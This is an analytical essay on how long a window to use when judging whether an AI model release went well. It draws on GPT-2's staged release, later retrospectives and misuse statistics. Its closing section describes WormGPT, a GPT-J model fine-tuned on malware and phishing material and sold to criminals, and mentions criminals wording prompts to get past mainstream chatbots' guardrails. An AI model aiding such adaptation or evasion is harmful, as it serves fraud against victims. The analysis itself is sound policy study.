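# Choosing the time horizon for judging whether an AI model release went well

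## What it means to judge a model release

In November 2019, OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far" of its language model GPT-2. In June 2024, Clark wrote in *Import AI 375* that every misuse OpenAI had listed in advance had by then happened, mostly with far better systems released much later.

Jack Clark worked at OpenAI in 2019 and helped write its report on the release, so the two verdicts on it come from much the same people. Both can be true. Each verdict comes from a retrospective, which is a dated look back at a release that gives a verdict on it. The evaluation window is the period after the release whose events count towards that verdict. Developers, journalists and governments use retrospectives to decide whether a release was a mistake and whether to handle the next one in the same way. A model that looks harmless after a month may look harmful after five years.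 The reverse also happens, when a feared harm never comes or comes from another developer's model.

### What a developer releases, and to whom

A trained language model is essentially a file of numbers, called parameters or weights. With hosted access, the developer keeps this file and runs the model on computers it controls, and people use the model through a website, an app or an API (a connection through which other programs send requests). The researcher Toby Shevlane calls the general approach structured access. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) describes it as offering capabilities through controlled interfaces, so that the developer can enforce its rules, monitor use and revoke access.

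A developer can also restrict hosted access to chosen partners. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released one underlying model under two names. Claude Fable 5 went to the general public with classifiers, separate AI systems that detect requests in areas such as hacking and biology and pass them to a weaker model. Claude Mythos 5, with some of those safeguards lifted, went to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. Anthropic was still dividing access this way in November, when it offered Claude Mythos 5.2 only to vetted organisations. Anyone judging whether such a release went well therefore has to say which version they mean, because a partner could misuse Mythos 5 while the public uses Fable 5 without trouble.

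An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. The developer can't recall or repair the downloaded copies and doesn't see what people do with them. Because people can train the model further, OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* advises anyone thinking of sharing weights to consider how a malicious party could modify them.

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) arranges the release options in six levels: fully closed, gradual or staged, hosted, cloud or API, downloadable, and fully open. Staged access is more a way of moving along the gradient than a place on it. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) points out that people also need computing power and technical skill to use what a developer has made available. A file that anyone may download today can therefore reach most of its eventual users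 years later, when hardware is cheaper and somebody has built an easy interface.

The form of release also determines how a developer can use an early verdict. The developer can restrict or switch off a hosted model that goes badly in its second month, but a verdict on an open-weight model can inform only the next release. The blogger thezvi concludes in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy* that a developer can responsibly move faster with closed deployment because it has better options when something goes wrong.

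### Staged release and the time between stages

Staged release means widening access in steps, by model size, group of users or feature, with time between steps to observe effects. OpenAI staged GPT-2 by size, publishing four increasingly large versions over nine months. Developers of hosted models more often stage access by group of users. Hosted access can also be a stage before the release of weights. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) recommends that a developer who wants to share weights first offer the model through an API, look for dangerous capabilities, and publish the weights only if it is confident that they pose minimal systemic risk.

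*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), the report on GPT-2, describes two uses for the time between stages of a release. The developer can study the risks and benefits of one model size before deciding about the next. Meanwhile, researchers can work on defences, and the public can get used to needing to distrust more of what it reads. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) puts more weight on outside experts, who can examine how people use the model at every stage. Anthropic used this time to develop safeguards. It gave Claude Mythos Preview, its first Mythos-class model, to a limited group in April 2026, and by June it had the safeguards it thought a public version needed.

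Each gap between release stages is also a short evaluation window, even if the developer doesn't think of it as one. A company that moves to the next stage after three months has judged the previous stage on three months of evidence, and any harm that takes longer to appear can't affect that decision. The early users may also be a poor sample. Vetted partners are among the people least likely to commit crimes with a model, so a period without incidents among them is decent evidence about faults in the product but rather weak evidence about what criminals will do once they have it.

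### Three questions behind one verdict

"Did the release go well?" is at least three questions:

1. Was the decision reasonable on what the developer knew, or could have found out, at the time?
2. Did events turn out well?
3. Did the release make things better or worse than the alternative would have?

People often answer one of these questions and think they have answered another. In 2025 OpenAI described its approach to GPT-2 as one of "outsized caution" relative to the apparent power of the systems of the day. Miles Brundage, who had worked on the release, objected in a post quoted in *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead criticizes the company for ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*. He wrote that releasing everything at once would probably have been fine "ex post", but that this did not make it responsible given the information available in 2019. The Decoder reports that the engineer Chip Huyen complained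 at the time of the release that staging it was not particularly useful, because others could easily replicate the work. Huyen was comparing the staged release with the alternative, so the complaint could be correct even if OpenAI's caution was sensible and nobody ever misused the model.

Baron and Hershey (1988) say the distinction between a good decision and a good outcome is basic to all decision analysts, and hold that information that arrives only after a decision is irrelevant to the decision's quality. Nextgov's *Good decision, bad outcome* (2022) gives an example: with a 95% chance of rain, it is sensible to take an umbrella, even if the day turns out dry. Almost everyone accepts the distinction in a case like this, but it is harder to apply when the outcome is a disaster. Psychologists study this tendency as outcome bias.

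### Two developers, one of them unlucky

Suppose two developers, North and South, finish equally capable models in the same month. They run the same tests, consult the same experts and get the same results. Each estimates a 1 in 20 chance that somebody will do serious damage with its model within five years, judges that the expected benefits justify the risk, and publishes the weights. Nobody misuses North's model, but in the third year a criminal gang uses South's to shut down a group of hospitals.

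In a retrospective after one year, both releases look fine. After five years, North's still does, but South's looks like a blunder. The two companies made the same choice on the same evidence, so if South was reckless, North was too. The four extra years showed how events turned out, which no one could have learned sooner, but they didn't change whether either decision was reasonable.

Whether South's release made things worse depends on what the gang would have done without it. If a third company published an equally capable model four months after South did, the gang could have used that one, and South's release may have done the hospitals little or no additional harm. If nothing comparable appeared for six years, most of the damage is due to South's release. The relevant measure is attributable harm, which is the harm with the release minus the harm expected without it, and only the harm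 with the release can be observed.

A longer window helps with this comparison up to a point. After five years, a judge knows when rival models appeared, which South could only guess at. But rivals react to releases, so their actual timetable is an imperfect guide to what they would have done otherwise. Clark suspects, for example, that OpenAI provoked more people into copying GPT-2 by holding it back than it would have with an ordinary open release. The judge also has to choose an alternative to compare against, such as no release, the same release a year later, or hosted access only. South could come out well against one of these and badly against another.

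Unlike readers of the story, a real judge doesn't know exactly what both developers knew, so later events can be evidence about how good the original risk estimate was. Suppose the evidence, properly read, supported a risk of either 1 in 20, as South said, or 1 in 2. A disaster is ten times as likely if the risk was 1 in 2 (0.5 against 0.05), so the attack on the hospitals should raise some suspicion about South's estimate. It should raise the same suspicion about North's, which was the same estimate from the same tests. Five years without a disaster are much weaker evidence in the other direction, because they are only about twice as likely if the risk was 1 in 20 (0.95 against 0.5).

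Many releases together are more informative than one. If a developer makes twenty releases, each with an accurately estimated and independent 1 in 20 risk of disaster, it has about a 64% chance of at least one disaster, so a single disaster is only weak evidence of poor judgement. The chance of four or more is under 2%, so a developer with that record was probably underestimating its risks. Long windows matter for this kind of scoring because a one-year-old release can't yet be counted as a success or a failure on a five-year estimate.

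Facts that existed when the decision was made can also come to light later. If a former employee reveals in year four that South had seen an alarming test result and ignored it, the verdict on South's decision should change, whether or not anyone ever attacked a hospital.

### When the clock starts

An evaluation window needs a clock start as well as a length. The clock start is the event from which the judge counts, which may be an announcement, the first limited access, general access, or the publication of weights. The Mythos class has several possible clock starts. Fortune (2026) revealed the new model's existence in March after a data leak, Anthropic announced it in April and gave access to selected partners, and the public got Fable 5 on 9 June. A one-year window could therefore close in March, April or June 2027. The June date also applies to a different model, because Fable 5 was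 a successor to Claude Mythos Preview.

A developer can also suspend hosted access to a model. Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after launch and later restored it, so the time since launch overstates how long anyone could use the models.

When to start the clock depends on the effect being judged. Outsiders can't misuse a model until they have access to it, so for misuse the clock should normally start with access. For competitors' responses it should normally start with the announcement, since they can react the same day. GPT-2 is the extreme case of how much this choice can matter. After nine months of experience, OpenAI reported no strong evidence of misuse, but it published that finding together with the weights of the largest version, so the finding covered zero days of public access to those weights.

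### Benefits on the same ledger

The benefits of a release belong in the same window as its harms, since any harm at all would condemn a release that had no benefits. In 2019 Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues listed code completion, grammar correction, poetry and games among the early uses of GPT-2, and counted that variety as a reason to publish the larger versions. Anthropic cites a report from the payments company Stripe that Fable 5 made a change across 50 million lines of code in a day, work that would have taken a team more than two months by hand. Because the figure comes from the company selling the model and one of its early customers, anyone judging the release later would need to find out how typical it was.

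Judging a release also means counting the drawbacks of caution. Anthropic says that Fable 5's safeguards trigger in fewer than 5% of sessions but sometimes catch harmless requests, and that at launch they sent most biology and chemistry questions to the weaker model. Some of those questions will have come from people doing useful research. A staged release that prevents a harm may also delay a benefit by some months, which a judge who counts only misuse would miss.

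Benefits also arrive at different speeds. Stripe had its finished code before the model was public. Anthropic's scientists used Mythos 5 to look for drug candidates against 14 protein targets and found strong ones for nine, which they were still investigating at launch. New medicines commonly take a decade or more to reach patients, so a retrospective written after one or five years could count Stripe's code but not any medicines.

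## GPT-2 judged after months and after years

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019, and people who worked on it published verdicts six months, nine months, five years and six years later. The verdicts differ partly because more had happened by the later dates and partly because the writers were answering different questions.

### Four stages in nine months

GPT-2 predicts the next word of a text, and by doing this repeatedly it can continue any opening that a user types, such as the first lines of a news story. OpenAI trained it on 8 million web pages, and its largest version has 1.5 billion parameters. OpenAI's announcement of 14 February, *Better language models and their implications* (2019), listed four malicious uses the company could imagine: writing misleading news articles, impersonating people online, automating abusive or fake posts on social media, and automating spam and phishing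 (messages that trick people into giving up passwords or money). But even on familiar subjects such as Brexit, the model produced reasonable text only about half the time, and it sometimes wrote about fires burning under water.

The fears had a political background. For *Artefacts of Intelligence*, Shevlane interviewed OpenAI staff about the decision. One senior member, whom Shevlane calls Cameron, remembered people telling him not to release the model before the US midterm elections of November 2018. That winter, Cameron was generating fake news about Theresa May on a laptop in an airport and was startled by how good the model had become.

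OpenAI published only a small version in February. It wrote that it was "not sure that it is the right decision today" and promised to discuss the strategy in public again six months later. In May it named the approach staged release and published the next size up. Two more versions followed, and with the last of them, in November, OpenAI gave its verdict on the nine months. (It had first given the three smaller sizes as 117, 345 and 762 million parameters.)

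| Published in 2019 | Parameters | Share of full size | Time in public by the November verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | 8% | about 9 months |
| May | 355 million | 23% | about 6 months |
| August | 774 million | 50% | 2 to 3 months |
| November | 1.5 billion | 100% | none |

From May, OpenAI also shared the unpublished versions with selected partners, so that outsiders could study the full model before the public had it.

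### What OpenAI and its partners measured

Researchers at Cornell University tested whether people believe what GPT-2 writes. In the first results, which OpenAI reported in August, 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles. A person had picked the GPT-2 articles from the model's output to imitate a disinformation team, so the 72% reflects human selection as well as GPT-2's writing.

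In a later Cornell survey, which OpenAI reported in November, readers gave the 355M version's text a credibility score of 6.07 out of 10, the 774M version's 6.72 and the 1.5B version's 6.91.

The August figures made OpenAI "generally more cautious" about releasing language models, but the November figures made it "more inclined to release" the largest one. Both reactions make sense, because in August it was comparing GPT-2 with real journalism and in November it was comparing the largest version with one already public, which scored only 0.19 points lower. But a developer who always compares with the previous stage can accept a large total increase in small steps. The score rose by 0.84 points between the 355M and 1.5B versions, and OpenAI had already accepted more than three quarters of that rise when it published the 774M version.

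Researchers at the Middlebury Institute's centre on terrorism and extremism tested whether extremists could adapt GPT-2. They fine-tuned it (trained it further on a smaller set of texts) on four ideological positions: white supremacy, Marxism, jihadist Islamism and anarchism. The fine-tuned models could produce propaganda for each. This showed that misuse was possible, but not that anyone was misusing the model. OpenAI knew of the result when it published the last version.

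The third set of measurements was about detection. OpenAI trained a classifier to tell GPT-2's text from human writing. It detected about 95% of the largest version's output, but OpenAI didn't think this was good enough to use alone. In August it had estimated that a working detector would need to be 99.9% to 99.99% accurate. Suppose GPT-2 wrote 10,000 of a million posts on a website. A detector that is right 95% of the time on both kinds of text would flag 9,500 of GPT-2's posts and 49,500 posts by people, so about five flags in six would be wrong. At 99.9% accuracy, fewer than one in ten would be. OpenAI published its detector anyway to help research, and acknowledged that this would also help adversaries evade it.

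Poor detection made it harder to judge the release as well as to defend against misuse. Nobody in 2019 could reliably scan the internet and count GPT-2's output, so OpenAI had to learn about misuse by other means. In May it listed evidence of use "in the wild" and experts' inferences about uses it couldn't observe. Shevlane finds that the process relied more on OpenAI's own monitoring than on the wider research community. When giving researchers access conflicted with limiting the spread of the model, OpenAI chose to limit the spread, which left fewer people looking for problems. Many researchers objected that they were well placed to study the risks.

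### "No strong evidence of misuse so far"

By November, OpenAI had seen some discussion of using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but no evidence of anyone writing code or documentation to do this, and no instances of misuse.

That is decent evidence against immediate, widespread misuse. If the published versions had let amateurs fill social media with convincing fake posts, somebody would probably have noticed within nine months. The same evidence is much weaker against small or hidden operations. If three groups had run spam campaigns with GPT-2 in 2019, and OpenAI had a one in five chance of noticing each, it would have had about a 50% chance of missing all three.

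The finding also rests mostly on the weaker versions, which had been public the longest. A rough substitute for the largest version had been available since late August, when two former Brown University students published their own copy, but that adds only about two months. OpenAI expected misuse to become more likely as text generators became more reliable and coherent, which is a reason not to apply the finding about GPT-2 to its successors. OpenAI was right to qualify the finding with "so far", and it also acknowledged that it couldn't be aware of all threats.

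OpenAI's experience with its next model, the much more capable GPT-3, gives some idea of how much it could have been missing with GPT-2. It began offering GPT-3 through an API in June 2020. By March 2022 the company had detected and stopped hundreds of actors trying to misuse the model, according to OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022). It had set up its monitoring with misleading political content and malware in mind, but the misuse it found included promotions for dubious medical products and roleplaying of racist fantasies, neither of which had featured much in its initial risk assessment.

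GPT-3 will have attracted more misuse because it was better, so the contrast doesn't prove that hundreds of people had quietly misused GPT-2. But OpenAI could also see far more of what people did with GPT-3, because their requests passed through its own computers. Somebody advertising pills with a downloaded copy of GPT-2 had no contact with OpenAI. OpenAI (2024) made the same point to the US government, saying that state-backed hackers it had caught using its hosted models could have run them on their own hardware if the weights had been public. A finding of "no evidence of misuse" is therefore weaker evidence that nobody misused the model when its weights are open than when it is hosted.

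### The copies, and how they affected the decision

In February 2019 OpenAI knew that others could reproduce GPT-2. It claimed only that its strategy would limit how many organisations did so at first and give the AI community more time to discuss the implications.

A day after the announcement, Jeremy Howard, who had helped to develop some of the methods behind such models, estimated how long it might take others to copy GPT-2. In *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2*, Howard (2019) calculated that training the model in a month would take 80 graphics processors and about $50,000 of rented computing, perhaps twice that with trial and error. Howard expected the first successful copy to take at least a couple of months. That would give people some time to prepare, but in the meantime a foreign power could easily afford $100,000 for a disinformation campaign, while the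 people trying to counter it might have no model to study. Howard couldn't decide whether OpenAI should release the model.

By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. For a while, other groups mostly held back their large models too. The company Hugging Face decided not to release the large version of GPT-2, the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington withheld the large versions of Grover, a similar model, and the start-up AI21 Labs released only a 345M version of its own text generator. When OpenAI published its 774M version that month, it reported that nobody had yet publicly released a full-size model.

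That changed within days, when Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues described in *OpenGPT-2* how two master's students with no experience of language modelling had trained a 1.5B model by adapting Grover's code. They put the cost at about $50,000 of cloud computing, which Google provided, and reported results similar to OpenAI's on most tests of how well the model predicts text. They published the weights, arguing that withholding them gave little protection because so many people could train a similar model, and that large language models were the best tools for detecting each other's output. Cohen told MIT Technology Review that withholding GPT-2 slowed research on countermeasures more than it slowed replication (*OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI*, 2019).

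Connor Leahy, who had also trained a copy of GPT-2, decided not to release it. In *Addendum*, Leahy judged the copy imperfect but thought somebody could use it as a shortcut to a better one. Withholding it could do little once the Brown team had published its own copy. A staged release works only until the least patient group capable of copying the model releases its version, which in this case took a little over six months.

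Clark says that withholding GPT-2 provoked copies, and gives OpenGPT-2, Grover and Salesforce's CTRL as examples. He is probably right about OpenGPT-2, whose makers said they started because of OpenAI's decision. But the number of copies is a poor measure of how far a capability has spread. If OpenAI had published everything in February, few people would have needed to train a copy, because anyone could have downloaded the original. The staged release meant that a person without $50,000 had to wait until late August, rather than February, to get a full-sized model. Another drawback may be that groups that learned to build such models out of irritation went on to build better ones sooner, but nobody has measured that.

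The copies also affected OpenAI's schedule. In May, it released the 355M version partly because of the likelihood and timing of replication, and it thought many others could already match that model. By November, other developers had released language models larger than GPT-2. OpenAI wrote that it had still kept to its original plan so that the community would have "a test case of a full staged release process". By then, the last stage could have done little to protect anyone from the 1.5B model and served mainly to complete the test case.

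OpenAI gave a simpler account in March 2024, saying that it had observed no significant misuse and that this had given it the confidence to release the full weights. This is true, but it omits the copies, the larger models and the words "so far". Someone who read only the 2024 account might think that GPT-2 had passed a safety test. In 2019, OpenAI had described the lack of observed misuse so far as one of several considerations.

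### Clark's verdict after five years

In June 2024, Clark, who had by then moved to Anthropic, found that every misuse on OpenAI's list had happened. He thought the misuses had come later than OpenAI expected and had so far mattered less than it feared. Perhaps the most disruptive use of language models was churning out low-grade content to make money online, which OpenAI hadn't listed as a malicious use.

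He says the timing was bad because he and his colleagues had asked what an evil OpenAI would do with the technology. But most people who might misuse a language model lack the skill or patience to set one up, so large-scale misuse didn't come until there were interfaces as simple as ChatGPT's. He saw the same pattern with images, where abuse rose after people built easy-to-use front ends for the image generator Stable Diffusion and other simple tools.

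Clark's assessment works well as a judgment of OpenAI's forecast, but it is harder to use as a judgment of the release, because nearly everything Clark counts happened with other models. A phishing email written with a 2023 system is evidence that OpenAI was right about where the technology was going. It counts as an effect of GPT-2's release only if that release made the later system arrive sooner, which Clark doesn't try to show.

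Clark argues that restraint couldn't have achieved much. He estimates that training GPT-2 cost $100,000 in 2019 and $500 in 2024, after doubling both figures to be cautious. The cost therefore fell 200-fold, halving roughly every eight months, and he concludes that nobody can control a technology that gets cheaper so fast. His argument is convincing over five years. Over six months, though, the price hardly fell, and $50,000 was still enough to stop most people. OpenAI's stated aim in 2019 was to gain time, so Clark is judging the release by a harder test than the one OpenAI set.

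At one point in the essay, Clark regrets that OpenAI made claims about misuse without doing enough experiments to support each one. It had compared synthetic news articles with real ones but had done nothing similar for impersonation. This criticism of the original decision is fair even on the day of the announcement, because OpenAI could have run the experiment beforehand.

He looked back to draw lessons for 2024, when he had become sceptical of proposals such as licences for AI developers. The bad timing of the GPT-2 forecasts is his main evidence that people in AI shouldn't base strict policies on risks they have only imagined. Someone who wanted stricter policies could stress that every listed misuse came true over the same five years.

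### OpenAI's account in 2025 and Brundage's reply

In March 2025 OpenAI gave a third account of GPT-2. It said it used to expect artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly an AI that can do most human work) to arrive in one sudden jump. It had treated GPT-2 with "outsized caution" because it thought practising on weak systems was the only way to prepare for that jump. It now saw progress as continuous, with developers learning from each system how to make the next one safe. The blogger thezvi quotes a harsher version of the passage, in which the caution was "disproportionate" to the systems' apparent power. It isn't clear which wording came first, but the difference matters a little, because "disproportionate" sounds like an admission of error, while "outsized" could describe a deliberate rehearsal.

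This verdict is about whether the decision was reasonable, but it cites no evidence about misuse of GPT-2, early or late. In 2024 OpenAI presented the staged release as a sensible experiment, and in 2025 as the product of a mistaken theory. The longer window doesn't explain this change, because the 2025 account doesn't rely on anything that happened in the extra year.

Brundage replied on X within days, and Nolan (2025) quotes his posts at length in *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history*. Brundage answered "None of it" to the suggestion that the caution rested on a belief in a sudden jump. He argued that GPT-2 was an early case of the "iterative deployment" that the company now favoured, because OpenAI had released the model incrementally and shared lessons at each step. He added that many security experts had thanked OpenAI at the time.

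The older evidence mostly supports Brundage. Clark recalls that the team looked at GPT-2 and saw all the successors it could build simply by making the model larger, which describes continuous progress. Cameron told Shevlane that progress was rapid and would get faster, and that publication habits had to change before the matter became serious. OpenAI is right that rehearsal was part of the motive, because Cameron also called withholding the model "a symbolic thing", and a second staff member agreed that there was some symbolism in it. But people can rehearse for rapid, continuous progress as well as for a sudden jump. All three witnesses took part in the decision or worked with those who did, and they spoke after the event. Still, Cameron and his colleague gave Shevlane their accounts years before OpenAI and Brundage disagreed about the decision.

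Brundage's larger worry was that OpenAI was setting up a burden of proof under which people would need "overwhelming evidence of imminent dangers" to act on a concern, and would otherwise keep shipping. If nine uneventful months and a few more quiet years are enough to make the caution of 2019 look silly, any precaution against an unlikely harm will usually look silly.

### Precedent and lost credibility

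A release can also change how developers and the public handle later releases. These effects take years to appear, and a count of misuse cases leaves them out.

OpenAI intended the GPT-2 release to set a precedent. In August 2019 Clark told MIT Technology Review that the field would need historical examples of how to handle high-stakes research, and that OpenAI was creating its own because none existed. Huyen had found staged release of little use for GPT-2 itself, but said it might be useful as a precedent because people would now see it as an option.

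Some labs showed restraint, at least for a time, including Hugging Face and AI21 Labs in 2019. OpenAI then put GPT-3 behind an API, partly so that it could widen access gradually and cut off people who misused the model. It also wanted to earn money, and selling access was a good reason to keep the weights private whatever happened with GPT-2. It is therefore hard to say how much of the later practice goes back to 2019, but the habit of widening access in steps has lasted. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes pausing internal access to a model built for long tasks after it behaved in unwanted ways, adding tests and monitoring, and then restoring limited access. OpenAI presents this as a success for iterative deployment.

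GPT-2 is a limited precedent because it was an easy case for staged release. Each version was two to three times the size of the one before and otherwise much the same. Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative told Nolan that iterative deployment works best with frequent releases and minor changes between them, and doubted that OpenAI's future systems would fit that pattern.

OpenAI began losing credibility immediately. VentureBeat reported in 2019 that François Chollet, creator of the Keras software library, and others called the announcement an irresponsible, fear-mongering publicity stunt. Clark remembers people seeing it as "weird marketing for a trinket". Press coverage soon dropped the caveats in OpenAI's statement. The Gradient's *OpenAI*, an appeal to the company to publish the model, mentions a flurry of stories about AI research becoming "too dangerous to release".

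In 2026, people still cite GPT-2 as proof that warnings about a new model are a false alarm. They argue that OpenAI held back a model that could barely write a coherent story, nothing terrible followed, and so the next warning is probably hype too. This is an obvious argument to make against a developer that restricts access, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview. It has some force, because Clark himself concedes that what looked imminent and significant was neither, and a forecaster's past mistakes are a reason to check the next forecast more carefully.

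The argument is weak evidence about a particular new model. Researchers can learn almost nothing about what a far more capable model can do from the fact that a 2019 system did little visible harm, and they can learn much more by testing the new model. The argument also depends on remembering the headline instead of the announcement, in which OpenAI said it feared spam and fake news and admitted that it might be wrong. It also ignores Clark's other finding, that the listed misuses did occur.

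The damage to credibility is still a real effect of how OpenAI handled the release, and a long-run verdict should include it even if the people who dismiss later warnings are reasoning badly. The lost trust will do little harm if every later warning also proves empty, but it could be the most harmful consequence of the episode if people ignore one good warning because they remember GPT-2.

| Date | Who | Verdict | Question it answers | What it counts |
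|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2019 | Huyen, in MIT Technology Review | Little use here, but may set a precedent | Was staging better than the alternative? | Ease of copying; precedent |
| November 2019 | OpenAI | No strong evidence of misuse so far | Did events turn out well? | Direct misuse |
| March 2024 | OpenAI | No significant misuse seen, which justified full release | Was the decision reasonable? | Direct misuse |
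| June 2024 | Clark | Right about the misuses, wrong about their timing and severity | Was the forecast right, and could restraint have worked? | Misuse of all language models; copies; cost |
| March 2025 | OpenAI | Outsized caution, from a view of AGI it has dropped | Was the decision reasonable? | No harms; a change of theory |
| March 2025 | Brundage, in Nolan | Sensible caution and a model for later practice | Was the decision reasonable? | What people knew in 2019; precedent |
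| 2026 | Sceptics of newer warnings | A false alarm | Did events turn out as feared? | Absence of early harm; lost credibility |

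## Why misuse appears late and how much a short window misses

Clark thought that most people who might misuse a language model had to wait until somebody built an easy-to-use interface. That wait is one of several delays between a release and the day the public learns of a harm. Together, these delays determine how much of the eventual harm a retrospective written after six months, one year, or five years can include.

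### Five steps from a release to a known harm

1. Adoption: people who might misuse the model hear about it, get access to it and find hardware that can run it.
2. Tool-building: somebody adapts the model to a harmful purpose, or wraps it in something that unskilled people can use.
3. Harm: somebody uses the model or the tool against a victim.
4. Discovery: a victim, a researcher or the police notice the harm and make it public.
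5. Attribution: somebody works out that an AI model was involved, and which one.

Latency is the time from a model's release to a harm that the release makes possible. It includes the time people take to adopt the model, build tools and carry out the harm. The reporting delay is the time from the harm until it has been discovered, made public and linked to a model.

The time each step takes can vary widely. A skilled criminal can skip tool-building and start on the first day. Discovery and attribution may take only days when the developer hosts the model, as OpenAI did with GPT-3, but can take far longer when the weights are open.

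Some harms are never traced to a model release. Someone who loses money to a phishing email can't tell from the email which model wrote it, or whether a model wrote it at all. The police may record the fraud promptly and still never connect it to a release.

### What a judge can conclude from silence

A retrospective that finds no misuse six months after a release rests on censored evidence, meaning that it excludes anything that happens after the window closes. Misuse may still occur later. Medical studies face the same problem. If researchers follow 100 patients for ten years and 90 are still alive at the end, they know that those 90 survived at least ten years, but not how long they will live. The average age at death of the other ten would be a poor estimate of the group's life expectancy because it leaves out the survivors.

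People underestimate how long AI misuse usually takes to appear when they work it out from the known cases. Suppose the true delay between a release and a harm averages 24 months, with many short delays and a few very long ones (an exponential distribution). A researcher who studies only the harms from a release's first year will find an average delay of about five and a half months, because the slower cases haven't happened yet.

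A period with no incidents is still some evidence that they are rare, and statisticians use the rule of three to work out how much. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for people who assess medical treatments, states the rule for patients: if none of *n* patients had a side effect, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its probability is 3/*n*. The same rule applies to time. If incidents happen independently at a constant rate of *r* per month, the chance of seeing none in *T* months is e^(−*rT*). That chance falls to 5% when *rT* is about 3, so after *T* months without an incident, a judge can rule out, with 95% confidence, any constant rate above 3/*T*.

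After six months with no reported incidents, the upper limit on the misuse rate is half an incident a month, or 30 over five years. OpenAI had nine months of experience with GPT-2 when it reported no strong evidence of misuse, and after nine months with no reported incidents the limit is four a year. Both limits hold only if people notice every incident. If they notice only one in five, the limits are five times as high, and nine months with no reported incidents are compatible with 20 incidents a year.

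These are upper limits, not forecasts. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a guide to drug monitoring, warns that using the rule to classify a side effect's frequency can make an effect nobody saw in trials look more common than it is.

The guide to reviews also tells readers to ask how thoroughly researchers looked for harm, how many patients they studied, and for how long. Someone judging an open-weight release can answer the question about time, but usually can't know how many people use the downloaded model.

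The rule's weakest assumption for AI models is that incidents occur at a constant rate. In a drug trial, the hundredth patient takes much the same pill as the first, but the number of people able to misuse a model changes from month to month after its release, and at first it mostly grows. If the rate of incidents starts at zero and rises linearly as adoption spreads, six months without an incident are compatible with as many as 300 incidents over five years, compared with 30 under a constant rate. The rate can also fall as criminals move on to better models. For example, few people were probably starting spam campaigns with GPT-2 in 2024. Anyone judging a release therefore needs at least a rough estimate of how the harms are spread over time.

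### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose that the latency of each incident follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 24 months, and that the reporting delay follows another with a mean of 6 months. Suppose also that the two delays are independent. I​n this invented case, the share of all eventual incidents that the public knows about by month *t* is

1 − (4/3)e^(−*t*/24) + (1/3)e^(−*t*/6).

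The table applies the formula to a release that will lead to ten incidents on average. The last column, adapted from the rule of three, is for a judge who has seen no incidents so far. It gives the largest expected number of eventual incidents that the judge can't yet rule out with 95% confidence.

| Months since release | Incidents that have happened | Incidents publicly known | Chance that none is known, if ten are expected | Most that silence leaves possible |
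|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 22% | 8% | 43% | 36 |
| 12 | 39% | 24% | 9% | 13 |
| 24 | 63% | 52% | 0.6% | 6 |
| 60 | 92% | 89% | about 0.01% | 3 |

At six months, more than a fifth of the eventual harm has happened, but the public knows about less than a tenth of that total. Someone who initially thought the release was equally likely to cause ten incidents or none should, if no incidents are reported, still think there is a 30% chance of ten after six months, about 9% after a year, and under 1% after two years. The absence of reports is therefore weak evidence early on, but it gets stronger quite fast in the second year.

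The same table helps when a few incidents are already known. Insurers set money aside for accidents that have happened but haven't been reported, and they estimate the number from how quickly past claims came in. Someone judging a release who knows of three incidents at month 12 can divide by 24% and expect a final total of about 13. With so few cases the estimate is very rough, and any total from 3 to about 37 would fit the evidence.

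Assuming an exponential delay favors short windows, because it makes the first month after release the most likely month for each harm. If somebody has to build a tool before anyone can do damage, there should be a lull at the start. If the average latency of 24 months is split into two consecutive stages, averaging 12 months for adoption and tool-building and another 12 until the harm, the public would know of under 3% of the incidents at six months, and the chance of seeing none of an expected ten would rise from 43% to 77%. By month 24 the difference is much smaller, with 44% of incidents known under the two-stage delay and 52% under the exponential one. The details of the delay therefore matter most to the people who judge earliest, when the least is known about it.

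### WormGPT, two years after GPT-J

EleutherAI, a group of open-source AI researchers, published the weights of GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter language model, in June 2021. Two years later, a seller began advertising WormGPT, a chatbot for cybercriminals that the seller said ran on GPT-J. Scientific American's *Criminal AI is Here* dates the launch to June 2023, while Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, says WormGPT emerged in July.

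Much of the delay seems to have come from criminals adopting GPT-J late. According to Scientific American, they first tried to get what they wanted from mainstream chatbots with carefully worded prompts, and started to download GPT-J when better guardrails made this harder. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so this source of demand didn't exist when GPT-J was a year old, in June 2022. Anyone judging the release then could hardly have predicted the demand from GPT-J itself.

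GPT-J's licence allowed almost any use, so the main obstacle was paying for a computer powerful enough to run it. WormGPT's maker trained GPT-J further on malware code, phishing templates and compromised business emails, then sold access through Telegram for between $70 and $5,600, so customers didn't need the hardware or skill to run the model themselves.

WormGPT was discovered quickly because its maker advertised it. On 13 July, SiliconANGLE's *Cybercriminals are using custom ‘WormGPT’ for business email compromise attacks* (2023) covered a report on it by the security company SlashNext. Tracing the service to GPT-J also depended on the maker. In an interview that Krebs on Security (2023) published on 8 August, he said it had used GPT-J since its launch, but he wouldn't discuss where its models came from. His claim is plausible, but sellers have reasons to talk up their products. When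 Sophos, another security company, looked through four criminal forums and marketplaces, it found users who doubted such tools, and allegations that some of WormGPT's imitators were scams.

The dates are easy to get wrong. SiliconANGLE wrote that WormGPT dated from 2021, but IBM gives 2021 as the year of GPT-J, and IBM's version fits the other accounts better. A reader who relied on SiliconANGLE's date would conclude that criminals had adapted GPT-J into WormGPT almost at once.

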